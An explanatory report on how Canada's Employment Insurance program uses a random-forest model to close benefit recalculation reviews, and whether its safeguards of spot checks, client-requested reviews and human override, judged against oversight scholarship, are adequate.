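# Spot checks, client-requested reviews and human override as safeguards in automated benefit decisions

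## How Canada's model closes benefit reviews, and where people step in

Some public bodies that pay benefits use a statistical model to decide which cases an officer need not look at. This kind of triage model predicts the outcome of each case, so that staff can work on the ones where something is likely to change and close the others. Closing cases this way saves time, but a mistaken closure leaves somebody on the wrong benefit with nobody working on the file.

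The clearest documented example is Canada's Employment Insurance (EI) program, where the review of an old claim can close if a model predicts that reassessing the claim would change nothing. As safeguards, officers recheck a random selection of these cases by hand, carry out the full review if the client inquires, and can override the model, with each override logged. How much protection this gives depends on how often the model errs and whether wrongly closed reviews get back to a person.

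### Why finished claims come back

Employment Insurance (EI) pays temporary income to people in Canada who have lost their jobs, and to workers who are off sick or caring for a new child. Service Canada, part of the federal department Employment and Social Development Canada, runs the program day to day. In 2024–25 it processed 3.2 million claims and the program paid out $23.8 billion, according to *Chapter 4*, the administrative chapter of the Government of Canada's yearly EI monitoring report.

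Each calculation is based on a record of employment, a form in which an employer sets out a worker's employment history. Service Canada uses these records to decide whether the person qualifies, at what benefit rate and for how many weeks. Employers issued nearly 12 million of them in 2024–25, and more than a third were used to establish a claim.

Many employers' records arrive late, and some are wrong. In a departmental study that the Government of Canada cites, employers met the filing deadline for 62.11% of records between 2017 and 2024, though most of the late ones arrived soon enough to do little damage. If a record is missing and the claimant can prove the hours and earnings, an officer can draw up an interim one, but the employer's version may arrive later with different figures. Employers also misreport hours, insured earnings or dates of employment, which can lead to the wrong start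 date, number of weeks or rate. In both cases, the department has already finished its calculation when it receives a new document that may contradict it.

An officer then recalculates the claim, fully reassessing it in light of the new information. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the dataset page for the current model, lists three possible results. If the original rate or number of weeks was too low, the officer adjusts the claim to make up the shortfall. If either was too high, the officer reduces the claim so that the department can recover the excess. If the original figures were correct, the recalculation takes officer time but leaves the claim unchanged.

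Most of what the public can learn about the model and the volume of this work comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies complete and publish for their automated decision systems. Employment and Social Development Canada has published two for recalculations, released on 28 June 2023 and 16 April 2024 according to the Open Government Portal. The 2024 assessment, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, lists about 300,000 recalculation work items a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic.

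The department attributes the long-run growth to web and electronic records of employment. It does not explain the link, but a likely reason is that an electronic record enters the claimant's file at once, without anyone having to send it in. It attributes the pandemic surge to "simplification measures", the temporary rules that sped up the payment of new claims. A work item is one task on a claim, and a claim can have several, so the 300,000 work items are not a count of people. The department does not state whether the 1.7 million covers a single year or the whole pandemic.

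During the pandemic, Service Canada moved staff to new claims so that people without an income would get paid, and the backlog of claims awaiting review grew sharply in 2021–22 and 2022–23. New hires could not clear it quickly, because an officer needs up to two years to learn the whole job. On 31 March 2023, only 681 officers were trained for complex reviews. The Government of Canada adds that such claims "offer few possibilities for automation", although the department had by then automated the closing of some of them.

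### One case, from new record to closed file

Suppose a worker lost her job in autumn 2019, drew EI over the winter and found new work in February. A year later, her old employer files a corrected record with slightly different insured earnings. Her claim is over, but the corrected record opens a recalculation work item, which waits to be processed.

Before the model, the claim would have waited for an officer. With the model, the department runs data on the claim from the EI production systems through a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree learns a sequence of yes-or-no questions from a random portion of past cases with known outcomes. A new case goes through every tree, and the most common outcome becomes the prediction.

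The model predicts whether the worker's benefit rate will increase, decrease or stay the same. If it predicts an increase or a decrease, her item gets priority in an officer's queue. The officer then does the recalculation in the ordinary way and may find that the prediction was wrong. If the model predicts no change, the program closes the item and her benefit stays the same, without an officer having compared the corrected record with the original. Neither assessment mentions a letter to the client, so she may never learn that a review was pending.

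Officers probably do not look at a case before it is closed, but this is not certain. In its 2023 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada answered that the system replaces a decision a human would otherwise make and does more than assist a decision-maker. Its 2024 answer was "partial automation", meaning that the system supports an officer with assessments or recommendations. The answer changed partly because the newer form asked a different question. The description of the process barely changed. In both years, the program closes recalculations that have no impact on the claimant and gives priority to the rest. This suggests that nobody examines the predicted no-change cases individually, since the program saves time by avoiding that work.

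Federal rules permit this. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its safeguards on a system's impact level, from I to IV, which the AIA score determines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department's model was rated level II in 2023 and level I in 2024, and both levels allow decisions without direct human involvement.

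A random forest's output can include how strongly its trees agree on an outcome, so an agency could close only the cases where nearly all the trees agree and send the rest to staff. The department mentions no such threshold, and it names the source of its data without listing the variables. It is also unclear what "no change" covers. A recalculation can alter the benefit rate or the number of weeks of entitlement, but both assessments describe the model's three categories in terms of the rate alone. The department may well have counted a change in weeks as a change when it trained the model, but it does not say so. If it counted only rate changes, a prediction of "no change" would be treated as correct for a claim with the right rate but the wrong number of weeks.

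### From a one-off run to a standing system

Employment and Social Development Canada built the model to reduce the number of old claims that officers had to review. The department's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023) describes reviews of claims from before March 2020 that were "competing for resources with more current and pressing work". Its 2023 assessment accordingly describes a "one-shot" model and a one-time decision on claims that are no longer active and don't affect current or future ones.

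In a later update to the dataset page, Employment and Social Development Canada reported that the implementation "proved successful" in July 2023, with over 40,000 claims completed. This figure shows that the department used the model at scale, but not how many of the closures were right. The update also does not separate claims closed on a prediction from claims that an officer finished after triage.

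A continuing system followed under a new name, the Employment Insurance Machine Learning Workload. It covers "terminated or dormant claims" in general, with no cut-off at March 2020. Employment and Social Development Canada says on its dataset page that it will keep using and testing the system to reduce inventories "in the coming years", and that it may replace the random forest with another method. One thorough check at the end could settle how well the model did on a closed batch of old claims, but a system that keeps taking in claims from new years, under changing rules and perhaps with a different algorithm, needs checking for as long as it runs.

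The 2024 assessment is slightly unclear about whether the system had already been deployed. The English text describes a model still in training and sets out steps to take "before deploying" it, while the French version, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique*, describes deployment as already done. The department's later *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* partly settles the matter by listing both the continuing system and the original backlog model among the tools the department "currently employs".

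How much of the backlog the model cleared is unknown. The inventory of claims pending review fell by half between March 2023 and March 2024. The Government of Canada credits "innovative workload triage" among other measures, but does not name the recalculation model. According to the 2023–24 edition of the government's report, the number of officers trained for these reviews rose from 681 to 1,260 over the same twelve months, which alone could account for much of the fall.

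### What the department promises

Override is the only one of the three safeguards that appears in both assessments. In both 2023 and 2024, Employment and Social Development Canada answered yes when asked whether the system enables human override of its decisions and whether it has a process to log overrides. Neither form has room for more detail, so the public does not know which officers may override a decision, on what grounds, or whether they must give a reason.

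In both years the department reported that an audit trail records every recommendation or decision the system makes, along with the version of the system that made it. It also reported both times that the audit trail does not show who the authorised decision-maker is, and that officers who use the system have no mechanism for giving feedback on it. An officer who notices the model repeating a mistake can presumably tell a manager, but cannot record the problem in the system except to the extent that the override log allows.

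Spot checks first appear in the record in 2024, when Employment and Social Development Canada writes that agents carry out "randomized manual spot checks" on claims with "no anticipated change in benefits". By this description, a person reviews a random sample of the claims the model would close, which is the right kind of sample for catching errors that nobody has complained about. The department calls the check a review and does not specify a full recalculation, though anything less could miss a change in benefits. It does not give a sample size, a schedule, or an error rate at which it would stop closing cases. It also does not say whether agents check claims before or after closure, or whether they know what the model predicted.

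Staff may have sampled some of the first 40,000 claims, but the 2023 assessment does not mention spot checks, so nobody outside the department can tell. The older questionnaire did not ask for a list of such measures. The department described them in 2024 in answer to a question added to the newer form.

The promise about client inquiries also dates from 2024, and it differs between the two official languages. In English, Employment and Social Development Canada commits officers to proceed with the recalculation if a client "makes an inquiry about their file". Read literally, this means that a person who calls with any question about an old payment gets a full review, even if they don't know such reviews exist. In French, the department tells clients that they can request a review of their file from expert EI agents. The client therefore has to ask for a review, and the text does not guarantee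 that a request leads to a recalculation. This difference is large for a person who doesn't know that a corrected record came in. Neither version explains how a call-centre representative would know that the caller's file contains a recalculation closed on the basis of a prediction.

This kind of client-triggered review is separate from reconsideration, the formal EI procedure for disputing a decision. In a reconsideration, a claimant or employer asks Service Canada to look at the decision again, and a different officer from the one who made it reviews the file. The department seems to have both routes in mind, since it also answered yes in each assessment when asked whether clients have a recourse process.

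The 2024 assessment mentions one more human check, but the department did not design it to catch the model's errors. The Integrity Services Branch, the department's investigative arm, reviews "undeclared contentious issues". Employment and Social Development Canada does not define the phrase, but the Government of Canada's examples of investigation findings suggest that it means facts a claimant withheld, such as unreported work and earnings, periods when the claimant was not available for work, or the real reason for leaving a job. An investigator looking for these facts starts from a suspicion about the claimant, while the error in a closed recalculation may be an employer's honest correction that nobody applied. An investigation might find such an error by accident.

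### An override needs an officer

For the cases that matter most, human override depends on the other two safeguards, so the three are not the independent chances to catch a mistake that they appear to be on paper. An officer must have the file open to override the model, and a case that closed on a prediction has no officer unless a spot check happens to select it or the client inquires.

Override corrects a wrong closure only after a spot check or a client-requested review has found it. Suppose the new earnings in the worker's corrected record would have raised her benefit rate, but the model predicted no change. If her item is in the random sample, an officer recalculates the claim, finds the increase and replaces the model's output with the correct one. If she calls about her file and the English promise holds, an officer makes the same correction. If neither happens, the error stands,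 however easy it is to override the model.

Officers can freely override the model when it predicts a change, since those cases go to the queue anyway. An officer who recalculates such a claim and finds that nothing changes has also departed from the model. It is not clear whether the department logs this as an override. This affects what any future count would mean, because overrides logged from the queue would give no information about closed cases.

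### Four outcomes and the rates they give

A table with four cells can show the possible errors. Its columns show what a correct recalculation would find, and its rows show what the model predicts. The counts are invented and assume 1,000 recalculations, 100 of which would lead to a change.

| | Benefit should change | Benefit should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts no change; the case closes | 40 wrong closures | 760 correct closures |
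| Model predicts a change; an officer reviews | 60 changes detected | 140 reviews without effect |

A wrong closure is a case closed as no-change when a correct recalculation would have raised or lowered the benefit. Some of the 40 people in the top left cell are owed money, and others keep money they were overpaid. Here "correct" means what the rules require, which may differ from an officer's result because officers make mistakes too.

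The wrong-closure rate, which statisticians call the false omission rate, is the share of closed cases that should not have closed as they did. In the example, it is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of real changes that reach an officer, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The base rate is the share of all recalculations that lead to a change. It is 10% in the example, close to the "around 10%" that Employment and Social Development Canada gave for its old claims in 2023.

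The two rates measure different things, so one can look good while the other looks bad. A wrong-closure rate of 5% may seem tolerable to a manager who wants to know whether a typical closure is safe. The detection rate matters more to a claimant whose benefit ought to change, because the model misses four in ten people in her position. The department has published only one performance figure, an accuracy of 90% on claims with no change, and it could refer to more than one ratio in the table.

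### What is not public

Neither assessment gives a wrong-closure rate, a detection rate or a count for any of the four cells. They also do not report how many spot checks officers have made or what they found, how many clients inquired, or how many overrides the log holds. The two dataset pages add the figure of 40,000 completed claims but no results for any safeguard. In the 2023–24 monitoring report, the Government of Canada covers claims processing, quality control and recourse at length but does not mention the recalculation model. The following year's chapter does not mention it either.

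The omission is more striking because the same chapter reports accuracy checks on other work. Since 2020 Service Canada has used a different AI model to process the comments that employers write on records of employment. The Government of Canada reports that this model handled 51.3% of the roughly 920,000 records with comments in 2024–25, with an accuracy of 99.6%. The chapter also reports on random samples of human work, including 504 EI accounts checked for payment accuracy and 43,641 processed files checked for errors by staff. The program therefore already draws random samples and publishes the results, but it has not done so for the closures. Some claims closed on a prediction may have fallen into those samples, but the government does not identify them.

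A peer review might have filled part of the gap. Employment and Social Development Canada states on the 2023 dataset page that the original project was peer reviewed, but does not report the findings there. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, amendments to the Directive in April 2023 required institutions to publish peer review findings before launching a system. It is uncertain whether this requirement applied to the original project, which was already under way and whose assessment was published two months later. The continuing system did not need a peer review because the Directive does not require one at level I.

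Another possible source is the federal AI Register. The Government of Canada opened it in November 2025 and, in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), presented it as a step towards public trust. The government describes the current version as an early one, compiled by staff from existing material such as AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, and warns that some entries are incomplete. A register compiled this way can easily repeat an AIA without adding to it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the whole register, found that many entries stress efficiency and reduced workload and give little detail on human oversight or evaluation. A second version is due by the end of 2026. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government plans a register with information on quality assurance and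 success metrics, where a spot-check result would belong.

The department may still have the numbers. If its answers in the assessments are accurate, it has an override log and an audit trail, and the officers who carry out spot checks presumably record their findings. An access-to-information request could in principle obtain these records. But the published evidence for judging the safeguards is limited to their design, the few figures in the assessments, and the results of similar checks elsewhere.

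## The case that light safeguards are enough

Employment and Social Development Canada's two assessments and the federal rules on automated decisions contain most of the case for its safeguards, though the department has not published a full defence of them. Few recalculations change a payment. When the model closes one by mistake, the sum is usually modest and an officer can still correct it, while a long queue of unread files also does harm. Officers should therefore spend their time on the files where the payment is likely to change, and the checks on the rest can be light.

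### What a wrong closure costs

In 2023 Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that recalculating an old claim had around a 10% chance of changing the benefit. Its worst case was a claimant entitled to a higher rate whose claim the model classified as "no change". It estimated that such a claimant would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900.

These figures give a ceiling on the harm. Suppose the department closed all of the roughly 300,000 recalculation work items that arrive each year without looking at them, and every change it missed was an increase. About 30,000 increases averaging $900 would go unpaid, so claimants would lose $27 million a year. Errors by Service Canada's own staff had an estimated financial impact of $547.4 million in 2024–25, about twenty times as much, according to the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Monitoring and Assessment Report*.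 The ceiling is approximate because the department's estimates cover claims from before March 2020 and its 2024 assessment left out the dollar figures. But the real loss is probably well below it, since some missed changes are decreases and the model does send some cases to officers.

In the invented table of 1,000 recalculations, triage selects 200 cases for officers to review, and they find 60 changes. They would find about 20 in 200 files picked at random. If half of the 40 wrong closures are missed increases of $900 each, claimants lose $18,000, an average of $22.50 for each of the 800 closures. A full review by an experienced officer very likely costs the department more than that.

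A closure can also work in the claimant's favour. If a correct recalculation would have lowered the benefit, the claimant keeps money that an officer would have recorded as a debt, perhaps years after they spent it. The government recovers such debts by deducting them from active benefits or from tax refunds and credits, or by agreeing a repayment schedule. The cost of leaving the overpayment alone falls on the EI account, which workers and employers fund through premiums.

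The department's claim that the losses are small is weaker than the total makes it look. The average loss is three times the median of $300, so a minority of people lose far more than $300. For example, if nine people lost $300 each and a tenth person lost $6,300, the median would be $300 and the average $900. In any group with this median and average, the half with the smaller losses can lose at most $300 each, or a sixth of the total, so at least five-sixths of the missing money belongs to the other half.

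In the published design, the model sorts cases into three categories, according to whether the rate will increase, decrease or stay the same. These categories cannot separate these people from the rest, because a $50 increase and a $5,000 increase fall into the same one. The department wants officers to work on cases with "a significant impact on claimants". It may use other information to rank the queue, but it does not describe any.

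### What the queue costs

The backlog argument is strongest for the years just after the pandemic. In 2022–23 Service Canada processed 76.2% of EI claims within 28 days, against a target of 80%, and 12%, or about 357,000 claims, took 50 days or more. Some of these claimants had lost their wages and did not yet know whether they would receive any benefits. Officers had less time to process their claims if they also had to confirm that older ones, such as those from 2019, were correct.

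Triage can help people with old claims too. If the model correctly predicts an increase, the claimant's file moves ahead of files that would lead to no change, and the money arrives sooner. In a queue ordered strictly by date, about nine in ten of the files ahead of the claimant's would lead to no change.

In the 2024 questionnaire, Employment and Social Development Canada answered "No trade-offs" to a question about trade-offs between client interests and program objectives. This leaves out the best reason to close a file unread, which is that accepting a small risk to one claimant allows faster service for others. That is a trade-off, and may well be a good one. To defend it honestly, the department would need to report how many officer hours the closures saved, what the officers did with those hours, and how much money claimants lost when their files were closed.

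### How often officers get it wrong

A full review by an officer is also an imperfect standard. Two programs that measure the accuracy of EI work both find a good deal of error.

The EI Payment Accuracy Review estimates how much of the money paid out was correct. Reviewers draw a random sample of accounts each month and check the employment records with the employers who issued them. In 2024–25 they examined 504 files and put payment accuracy at 93.3%, against a target of 95%. Accuracy had been below 95% in each of the three previous years. Claimants' errors accounted for 3.8% of the total payout, employers' errors for 0.6% and staff errors for 2.3%. The recurring staff errors are not asking for more information when something is missing or unclear, and making decisions that don't comply with the law or policy.

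The second program, Processing Excellence, Accuracy and Quality, checks how well individual officers apply the rules. Its reviewers check a set number of randomly chosen files for each member of the processing staff. In 2024–25, they reviewed 43,641 files and found that 81% had no error affecting the client's payment, entitlement or eligibility, just above the 80% target. The remaining 19% includes both potential and confirmed errors, so fewer than 19% of files had a confirmed error.

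The two results are compatible because one is measured in dollars and the other in files. A file can contain an error worth a few dollars, or a suspected error that turns out to be worth nothing.

Comparing the 81% with the model's reported 90% accuracy doesn't show that the model is better than the officers. The quality program examines officers' work, and a case closed on the model's prediction may contain none. The program also gives each officer a similar number of reviews, regardless of how many claims they handle, so its result is not a simple estimate for all files. And it covers processing in general, while the model works only on claims that have received new information. Officers may do better or worse on those claims than on the rest, but the government describes claims pending review as more complex than other work, which suggests they do worse.

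The payment review would be unlikely to detect the model's errors. EI paid out $23.8 billion in 2024–25, so even the $27 million ceiling is about 0.1% of the total. A sample of 504 accounts cannot reliably detect a change that small. Many of the affected payments also belong to earlier years.

The accuracy figures support a modest version of the department's argument, that errors would remain even if every case went to an officer. To manage human error, the government samples officers' work, gives staff feedback and publishes the results, and in 2024–25 its EI Quality Council endorsed a plan with 21 activities to reduce mistakes. If officers' mistakes are a reason to accept the model, it seems reasonable to make the same checks a condition of accepting it.

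### How the rules match safeguards to impact

The department did not decide alone how strict its safeguards would be, because many of its duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* depend on the system's impact level. Level I decisions have little to no impact, and their effects are often brief and reversible, while level IV decisions have a very high impact and effects that are often irreversible and perpetual. A level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board.

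This follows a principle of Canadian administrative law that people are entitled to more protection when a decision matters more to their rights and interests. The Directive adopts this principle in its definition of procedural fairness. The principle is also practical, because if every system needed the same expert review, training and sign-off, a department would put as much effort into a $300 correction as into a decision to admit someone to the country.

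The 2023 text of the Directive, which applied when the department completed its second assessment, imposes duties even at the lowest level. Departments must test each system for unintended bias before launch, monitor its outcomes on a schedule, tell clients about any recourse they have, and publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. Spot checks could meet the monitoring duty, but the department would still have to publish information on effectiveness.

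The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The basic structure survives, and Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes a mandatory assessment that scores each system's risk and attaches matching obligations. However, the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in May 2024 to 65 and 41 now.

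According to Button's consultancy article *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, systems that departments developed or procured before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to adapt to the amended rules. The recalculation model is one of them, so if that date is right, the amended rules now apply to it in full. Both published assessments predate the amendments, and the level I rating comes from a version of the questionnaire that the government has since replaced.

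### A higher score and a lower level

Between 2023 and 2024 the model's risk score rose from 27 to 30 points, yet its impact level fell from II to I. The answers that account for the difference are these:

| Question | 2023 answer and points | 2024 answer and points |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Partial automation: 2 |
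| Connects with other IT systems? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| Consequence of not deploying | Not asked | Service not timely or efficient: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Not asked | Little to none: 1 |
| All other scored answers | 21 | 21 |
| **Total** | **27** | **30** |

The new answers raised the score overall, so they cannot explain the lower level. The boundary between the levels must have moved, because 27 points was enough for level II in the older version of the tool, while 30 points was still level I in the newer one. Neither assessment gives the cut-off, but the level probably depends on a system's share of the maximum score. The newer questionnaire has more scored questions, so a department would need more points to reach the same share.

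The changed answers may still have mattered. If the department had again answered yes on public scrutiny, the score would have been 33, which might have reached level II. The department gives no reason for the change, although both assessments concern the same benefit program and were published less than a year apart.

The move to "partial automation" is also debatable. The Government of Canada's later *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines a decision as fully automated when the system makes it "on its own about a client", and as partially automated when the system contributes to it, for instance by giving an officer a recommendation or by making one of several decisions that lead to the final one. The department's answer fits the workload as a whole, since officers decide the cases in which the model expects a change. But when a case is closed without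 an officer looking at the file, the prediction is the last step, and full automation is the better description.

The score depends little on what a mistake would do to a claimant. In 2024, 18 of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and draws on several sources. Only seven came from questions about how long and how severely the decision would affect people and the environment. The department answered these questions itself and always chose answers at the mild end, which were worth one point each. None of the scored questions is about the error rate. The department mentioned the model's 90% accuracy in a text box, but a much less accurate model would have received the same score if the department had still judged the impact to be small.

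The safeguards did not change the score either, which was the same before and after mitigation in both years. The questionnaire scores mitigation separately, with two points for allowing override, one for logging it and two for having a recourse process. Random spot checks earn no points, although they are the only one of the three safeguards that can find errors without waiting for someone to open the file.

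At level I, the department no longer needed an expert peer review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms is required only from level II. It also no longer had to post a plain-language notice in every service channel, including online, mail, phone and in person, or document how the system works for staff training. Level I requires only a general explanation of common results, whereas level II requires an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit.

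That general explanation still has to cover the input data, the criteria and the principal factors behind a decision. The department describes the criteria only by naming its method and the source of its data, so a claimant could not learn why the model predicted no change in a case like theirs.

### An error nobody knows about

In both assessments, the department called the impact of its decisions "reversible" and "most likely to be brief". "Reversible" is clearly right in one sense, because an officer can later recalculate a wrongly closed claim and pay the difference. Many mistakes in medicine or policing cannot be corrected afterwards.

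But an officer can reverse an error only after someone notices it, so an underpayment that neither a spot check nor a client inquiry uncovers is permanent in practice. Removing the notice duty makes clients less likely to come forward. A worker could learn from a notice on the EI website that a model closes some reviews and that she can ask about hers, but not that her own case had closed.

The claim that the loss is brief is harder to defend. The department's reason in 2023 was that the old claims were inactive and did not affect any others. This shows that the error will not spread to other claims, which limits the damage, but not that the loss is brief. Someone who is missing $900 from an old claim is still missing it five years later unless an officer pays it.

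The argument also fits the continuing system less well, because that system covers dormant claims as well as terminated ones. If a dormant claim can become active again, an uncorrected rate could affect new payments. The 2024 assessment does not address this. The department answered the question about why the impacts are reversible and brief with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It used the same paragraph to explain the effects on rights and on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The assessment therefore contains no good case for reversibility, although one may exist.

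### Which alternative is realistic

A wrong closure looks harsh if an officer would otherwise have reviewed the file the next month, because the claimant loses a correction. But if nobody would ever have reached the file, the claimant loses nothing, and the people whose cases the model moved to the front of the queue benefit.

For the original backlog, the second comparison was partly persuasive. The files were already several years old, new claims kept arriving and trained officers were scarce. Still, an open file has some chance of being reviewed even in a long queue, while a closed file has none unless one of the safeguards brings it back. In the invented example, triage gives 60 people an earlier correction but leaves 40 without one. Working through the whole queue would eventually correct all 100. Triage is better if the queue would never be finished, but this is much less clear if finishing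 it would take two years.

Conditions have since improved. In March 2025 there were 2,038 officers trained for complex reviews, three times as many as two years earlier, and the Government of Canada reports that the inventory of claims pending review fell to its target level in 2024–25. The department's reasons for automating have shifted accordingly. In 2023 it cited only the existing backlog, and in 2024 it added lower transaction costs. Saving money is a legitimate aim for a public program, but it is a weaker reason to leave a claimant underpaid than the need to pay someone else who has no income. The department could reply that the queue stays short partly because the model keeps closing cases, and that without it, 300,000 new work items a year would soon fill the queue again. This is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how many cases the model closes each year.

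The department could improve the present arrangement without fully reviewing every file. It could keep closing most predicted no-change cases and also post a notice, commission an outside review of the model and publish what its spot checks find. These steps would take very little of the officer time that triage is meant to save, so the shortage of officers cannot justify leaving them out.

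## The case that these safeguards promise too much

Light checks are justified only if they work, and the department has published no evidence that they do. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules on human oversight often lack such evidence. Scholars of data protection law raise a separate objection, which would apply even if the model were almost always right. They think a person whose case is closed by a machine should know this, learn why, and be able to reach a human who can change the result. These writers were discussing other systems, such as credit scores, visa screening and facial recognition, so some of their arguments fit the EI model better than others.

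### An ability nobody has shown

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that provide for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Canada's Directive is among the 14 because a human must make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. Green argues that these policies rest on the assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

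He concludes that most research contradicts this. People often show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and when they do override an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

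One problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

Green also thinks that weak oversight does harm by making a poor algorithm look safe. The Austrian Public Employment Service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When critics pointed to its limits, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

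He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before launch, it would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can do the checking it plans to give them. Laypeople would take part in the early experiments and practitioners in the later ones. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system. He would have everyone assume that the oversight doesn't work until the agency has evidence that it does.

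Judging by the public record, the EI safeguards do not meet this standard. Employment and Social Development Canada has published no test of whether officers notice the model's mistakes. It also reported in both assessments that it had consulted no external stakeholders.

Green's criticism applies to some of the safeguards more than others. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, and when the program closes a review, probably no officer is present at that moment. His evidence applies most directly to override, where an officer has both the file and the prediction and must choose between them.

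He deals separately with reviews that people have to request after an automated decision. These leave the work to someone the decision has already harmed and who may not know how to ask for one. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left people to disprove automated debts. Client-triggered review in the EI program has a worse form of this weakness, since an underpaid client may not even have a letter to respond to.

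Most of the criticism does not apply to spot checks. An officer who fully recalculates a claim does their ordinary job, using the employer's record and the rules, and does not have to judge a prediction. The criticism does apply if the officer can see that the model predicted no change, so a spot check is more useful when the officer doesn't know the prediction. If the department published the results, spot checks could also provide some of the monitoring Green wants.

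### The person nearest the mistake

A human check also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's summary of Elish's comparison, the human in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, which protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator.

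Green describes a case of this in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its human operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls such blame "scapegoating" and adds that the failures are often outside the human's control because they depend on how others designed the arrangement.

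No operator oversees each closure as it happens. If a wrong one came to light, the blame might fall on an officer whose spot check had missed it, on a call-centre representative who answered the client's question without starting a recalculation, or even on the client for not asking. None of these people chose the model or decided how many closures to check. The department reports that it has assigned accountability for the system's design and maintenance, but does not say to whom.

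In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) question the decision to add a person at all. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, assuming the pair will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues argue that a human and an algorithm working together have distinct problems and need their own rules. They therefore recommend that lawmakers decide which role they want the person to play, and regulate the whole system using what engineers know about how people work with machines.

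An officer who carries out spot checks measures how often the model is wrong. An officer who responds to an inquiry has to correct one client's file, which takes the authority to change the benefit and some way of seeing that the program closed a review. The EI assessments don't define the roles in this way. Officers who override the model could also help its developers improve it, but the department reports no mechanism for their feedback.

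### How defenders can answer Green

Some evidence supports removing people from the process. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) objects to the legal impulse to require a human in the loop, citing significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care, transportation and public administration. If officers are poor judges of a good model's output, requiring them to approve every closure could be very expensive while correcting few errors.

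Green accepts part of this. He would let an algorithm make most or all of the decisions where the task needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The department answered in both years that its system neither makes nor replaces decisions that need judgement or discretion. Closing a review also resembles what Green calls a "pure prediction problem", since an officer can recalculate any closed claim and find out whether the prediction was right, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released.

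Defenders can add that Green intends his proof for uses whose stakes are above some threshold, and a median loss of $300 may fall below it. They can also say that an agency learns most about a safeguard by running it. The first batch of over 40,000 completed claims would have been a good opportunity to learn this way.

These are good arguments for using the model, but they don't show that the safeguards work. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous evaluation and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The department has published the name of its method and an accuracy figure of 90%. An agency that asks people to trust the model because humans check it has to show which errors those checks catch.

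### When not looking is a decision

The objection about rights starts when the program closes the review of the worker's corrected record. Her payment stays the same, but the closure settles an open question about it without an officer's decision.

In 2023 Employment and Social Development Canada called this step a "one-time single decision whether or not to recalculate" an older claim. It also lists both versions of the model among its "automated decision-making solutions". According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), an automated triage system determines the type or quality of human judgement that each case receives. In the EI program, a predicted no-change case may receive none.

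Governments have argued that triage falls short of a decision. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave higher-risk applicants more scrutiny. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool before a court heard the case. The same reply would be weaker for the EI model, because the Home Office tool set how closely officers looked at an application, while the EI program closes some reviews, probably without any officer looking at them.

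Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". This is simple enough to apply when a machine makes one decision about one person. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale found five complications when a process has several stages, some manual and some automated.

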